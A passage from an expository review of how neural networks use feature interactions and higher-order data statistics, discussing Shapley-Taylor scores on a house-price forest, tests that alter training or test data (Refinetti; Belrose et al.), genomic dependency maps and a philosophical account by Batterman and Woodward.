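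In the preprint's experiments on two image classifiers, by contrast, pixels well inside an object interacted more with their neighbours than pixels near its edge did. Neighbouring pixels inside an object also tend to be similar, so correlation and interaction seem to rise together here. But Singhvi and colleagues did not measure the pixel correlations, and they explain the low scores at edges differently, saying that a changed pixel there blends in with the edge.

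Dhamdhere and colleagues applied the Shapley-Taylor index to a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. The model predicted house prices using the Boston housing data, which has 506 data points and 13 features. Most of the influential pairs of features acted as substitutes. For example, when the predicted price was below average, the main effects were negative but the pair scores were positive, so two unfavourable features together lowered the predicted price by less than the sum of their separate effects. Dhamdhere and colleagues think this is because the features are correlated.

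They did not test this explanation. They replaced absent features with training averages, which form a single baseline, so the correlation cannot have entered through the value function and could only have had an effect by shaping the trees during training. That could happen if two features carry much the same information and the trees learn to lower the predicted price when either is unfavourable. But actual house prices may also respond less to a second drawback than to the first. A forest also averages prices from its training data, so it can't predict below the lowest of them. Training forests on simulated prices, once with correlated features and once with independent ones, would help separate these explanations.

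### Tests that change the data

Changing a statistic is a more direct way to find out whether a network uses it. Refinetti and colleagues changed the statistics of the training data. They trained ResNet18, an image network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and on three imitations of it. They always measured accuracy on real CIFAR-10 test images.

| Imitation of the training images | Steps for which accuracy matched training on real images |
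|---|---|
| Random images with the mean and covariance of each class | about 50 |
| Images from a generative network for each class | about 1,000 |
| More realistic images from a diffusion model | about 2,000 |

For the first 50 steps, means and covariances were enough to explain the network's accuracy. After that, it must have used higher-order statistics that the simplest imitation lacked. This experiment tests what the network learned from the data during training, which an interaction score for the finished network cannot do.

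Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, reversed the procedure. They trained networks on real images and changed the test images instead, in two ways:

- Grafting gives images of one class some statistics of another. For example, a picture of a dog keeps its shapes but takes on the pixel values typical of goldfish pictures. If the network relies on those statistics, it should now answer "goldfish".
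- Deletion replaces real images with random ones that keep the means and covariances of their class and are otherwise as disordered as possible. If the network relies only on those statistics, its accuracy should not suffer.

Early in training, networks largely passed both tests. When the researchers grafted the distributions of single pixel values, the networks tended to assign the images to the new class between roughly 16 and 4,096 training steps, most often at about 512. On images with only the original means and covariances, the error first fell, then rose as the networks became sensitive to higher-order statistics.

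Belrose and colleagues also tested Pythia, a series of language models, on artificial text that matched real text only in the frequencies of single tokens or of neighbouring pairs. They proved that these frequencies are the text counterpart of means and covariances. The error on the artificial text again fell and then rose, but it fell a second time later in training, as the models learned to infer the text's statistics from the prompt.

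The theory behind these tests agrees with the microphone example. Belrose and colleagues expand the network's error as a Taylor series around the average input and take the mean over the data. Each term multiplies a statistic of the data by a derivative of the error. For a pair of inputs, the term is

Cov(xᵢ, xⱼ) · (mixed second derivative of the error at the average input).

For the two recordings, this is 1 · (−2) = −2. The product is zero if the inputs do not vary together or if the derivative is zero, so a strong interaction or a strong correlation alone contributes nothing. Unlike Price's theorem, the expansion also includes higher-order statistics, but its series must converge over the range of the data.

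These tests change thousands of statistics at once, so unlike interaction scores, they cannot identify a particular pair of pixels. The artificial images are also so unnatural that a trained network may fail on them for several reasons. Those based on CIFAR-10, for example, look nothing like aeroplanes or cats. One possible reason for failure is that pixel values can lie outside the range of real images, so Belrose and colleagues also produced versions whose values stay within it.

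Researchers have trained biological models on different sets of species, which allows a more natural comparison. Tomaz da Silva and colleagues computed dependency maps for 266 human transfer RNAs, short molecules with a well-known folded shape. Models trained only on human DNA had not learned this shape to any meaningful degree. Models trained on many species had learned at least parts of it, even when their training data contained no human DNA. The dependencies thus came from variation across species. Here the scores help show what the models learned from their training data, but only because the researchers could compare models with different training sets. The models differed in design too, although the pattern held across designs.

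Image networks have so many adjustable weights that classical learning theory cannot explain why they work on new pictures. In *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, the philosophers Batterman and Woodward (2025) look for the explanation in the structure of real images, which contain higher-order correlations (those among more than two pixels) and have much the same statistics at every resolution. They argue that networks succeed by finding these correlations.

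They also separate this question from how to explain a network's decisions to people. The correlations might be too complicated to match any category a person would recognise. Their claim is about what networks learn and rely on, so high interaction scores would not confirm it. The perceptron of Refinetti and colleagues used a fourth-order statistic with an additive sum.

One link between higher-order statistics and interactions holds for any data. If every pair of features has the same joint distribution in two classes, a function made up only of main effects and pairwise interactions has the same average in both classes. A model whose average output differs between the classes must therefore contain an interaction among at least three features.

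Even this link depends on which output we examine. Suppose the inputs are strings of three bits, and the two classes are strings with an even and an odd number of ones. In both classes, every pair of bits is distributed like two fair coin flips, and the average number of ones is 1.5. Yet a model that guesses "even" whenever there are at least two ones is correct 75% of the time. The count is additive, and the three-way interaction appears only when the model turns the count into a guess. Interaction scores computed on the count would therefore be zero, although the model's success depends entirely on a three-way association.
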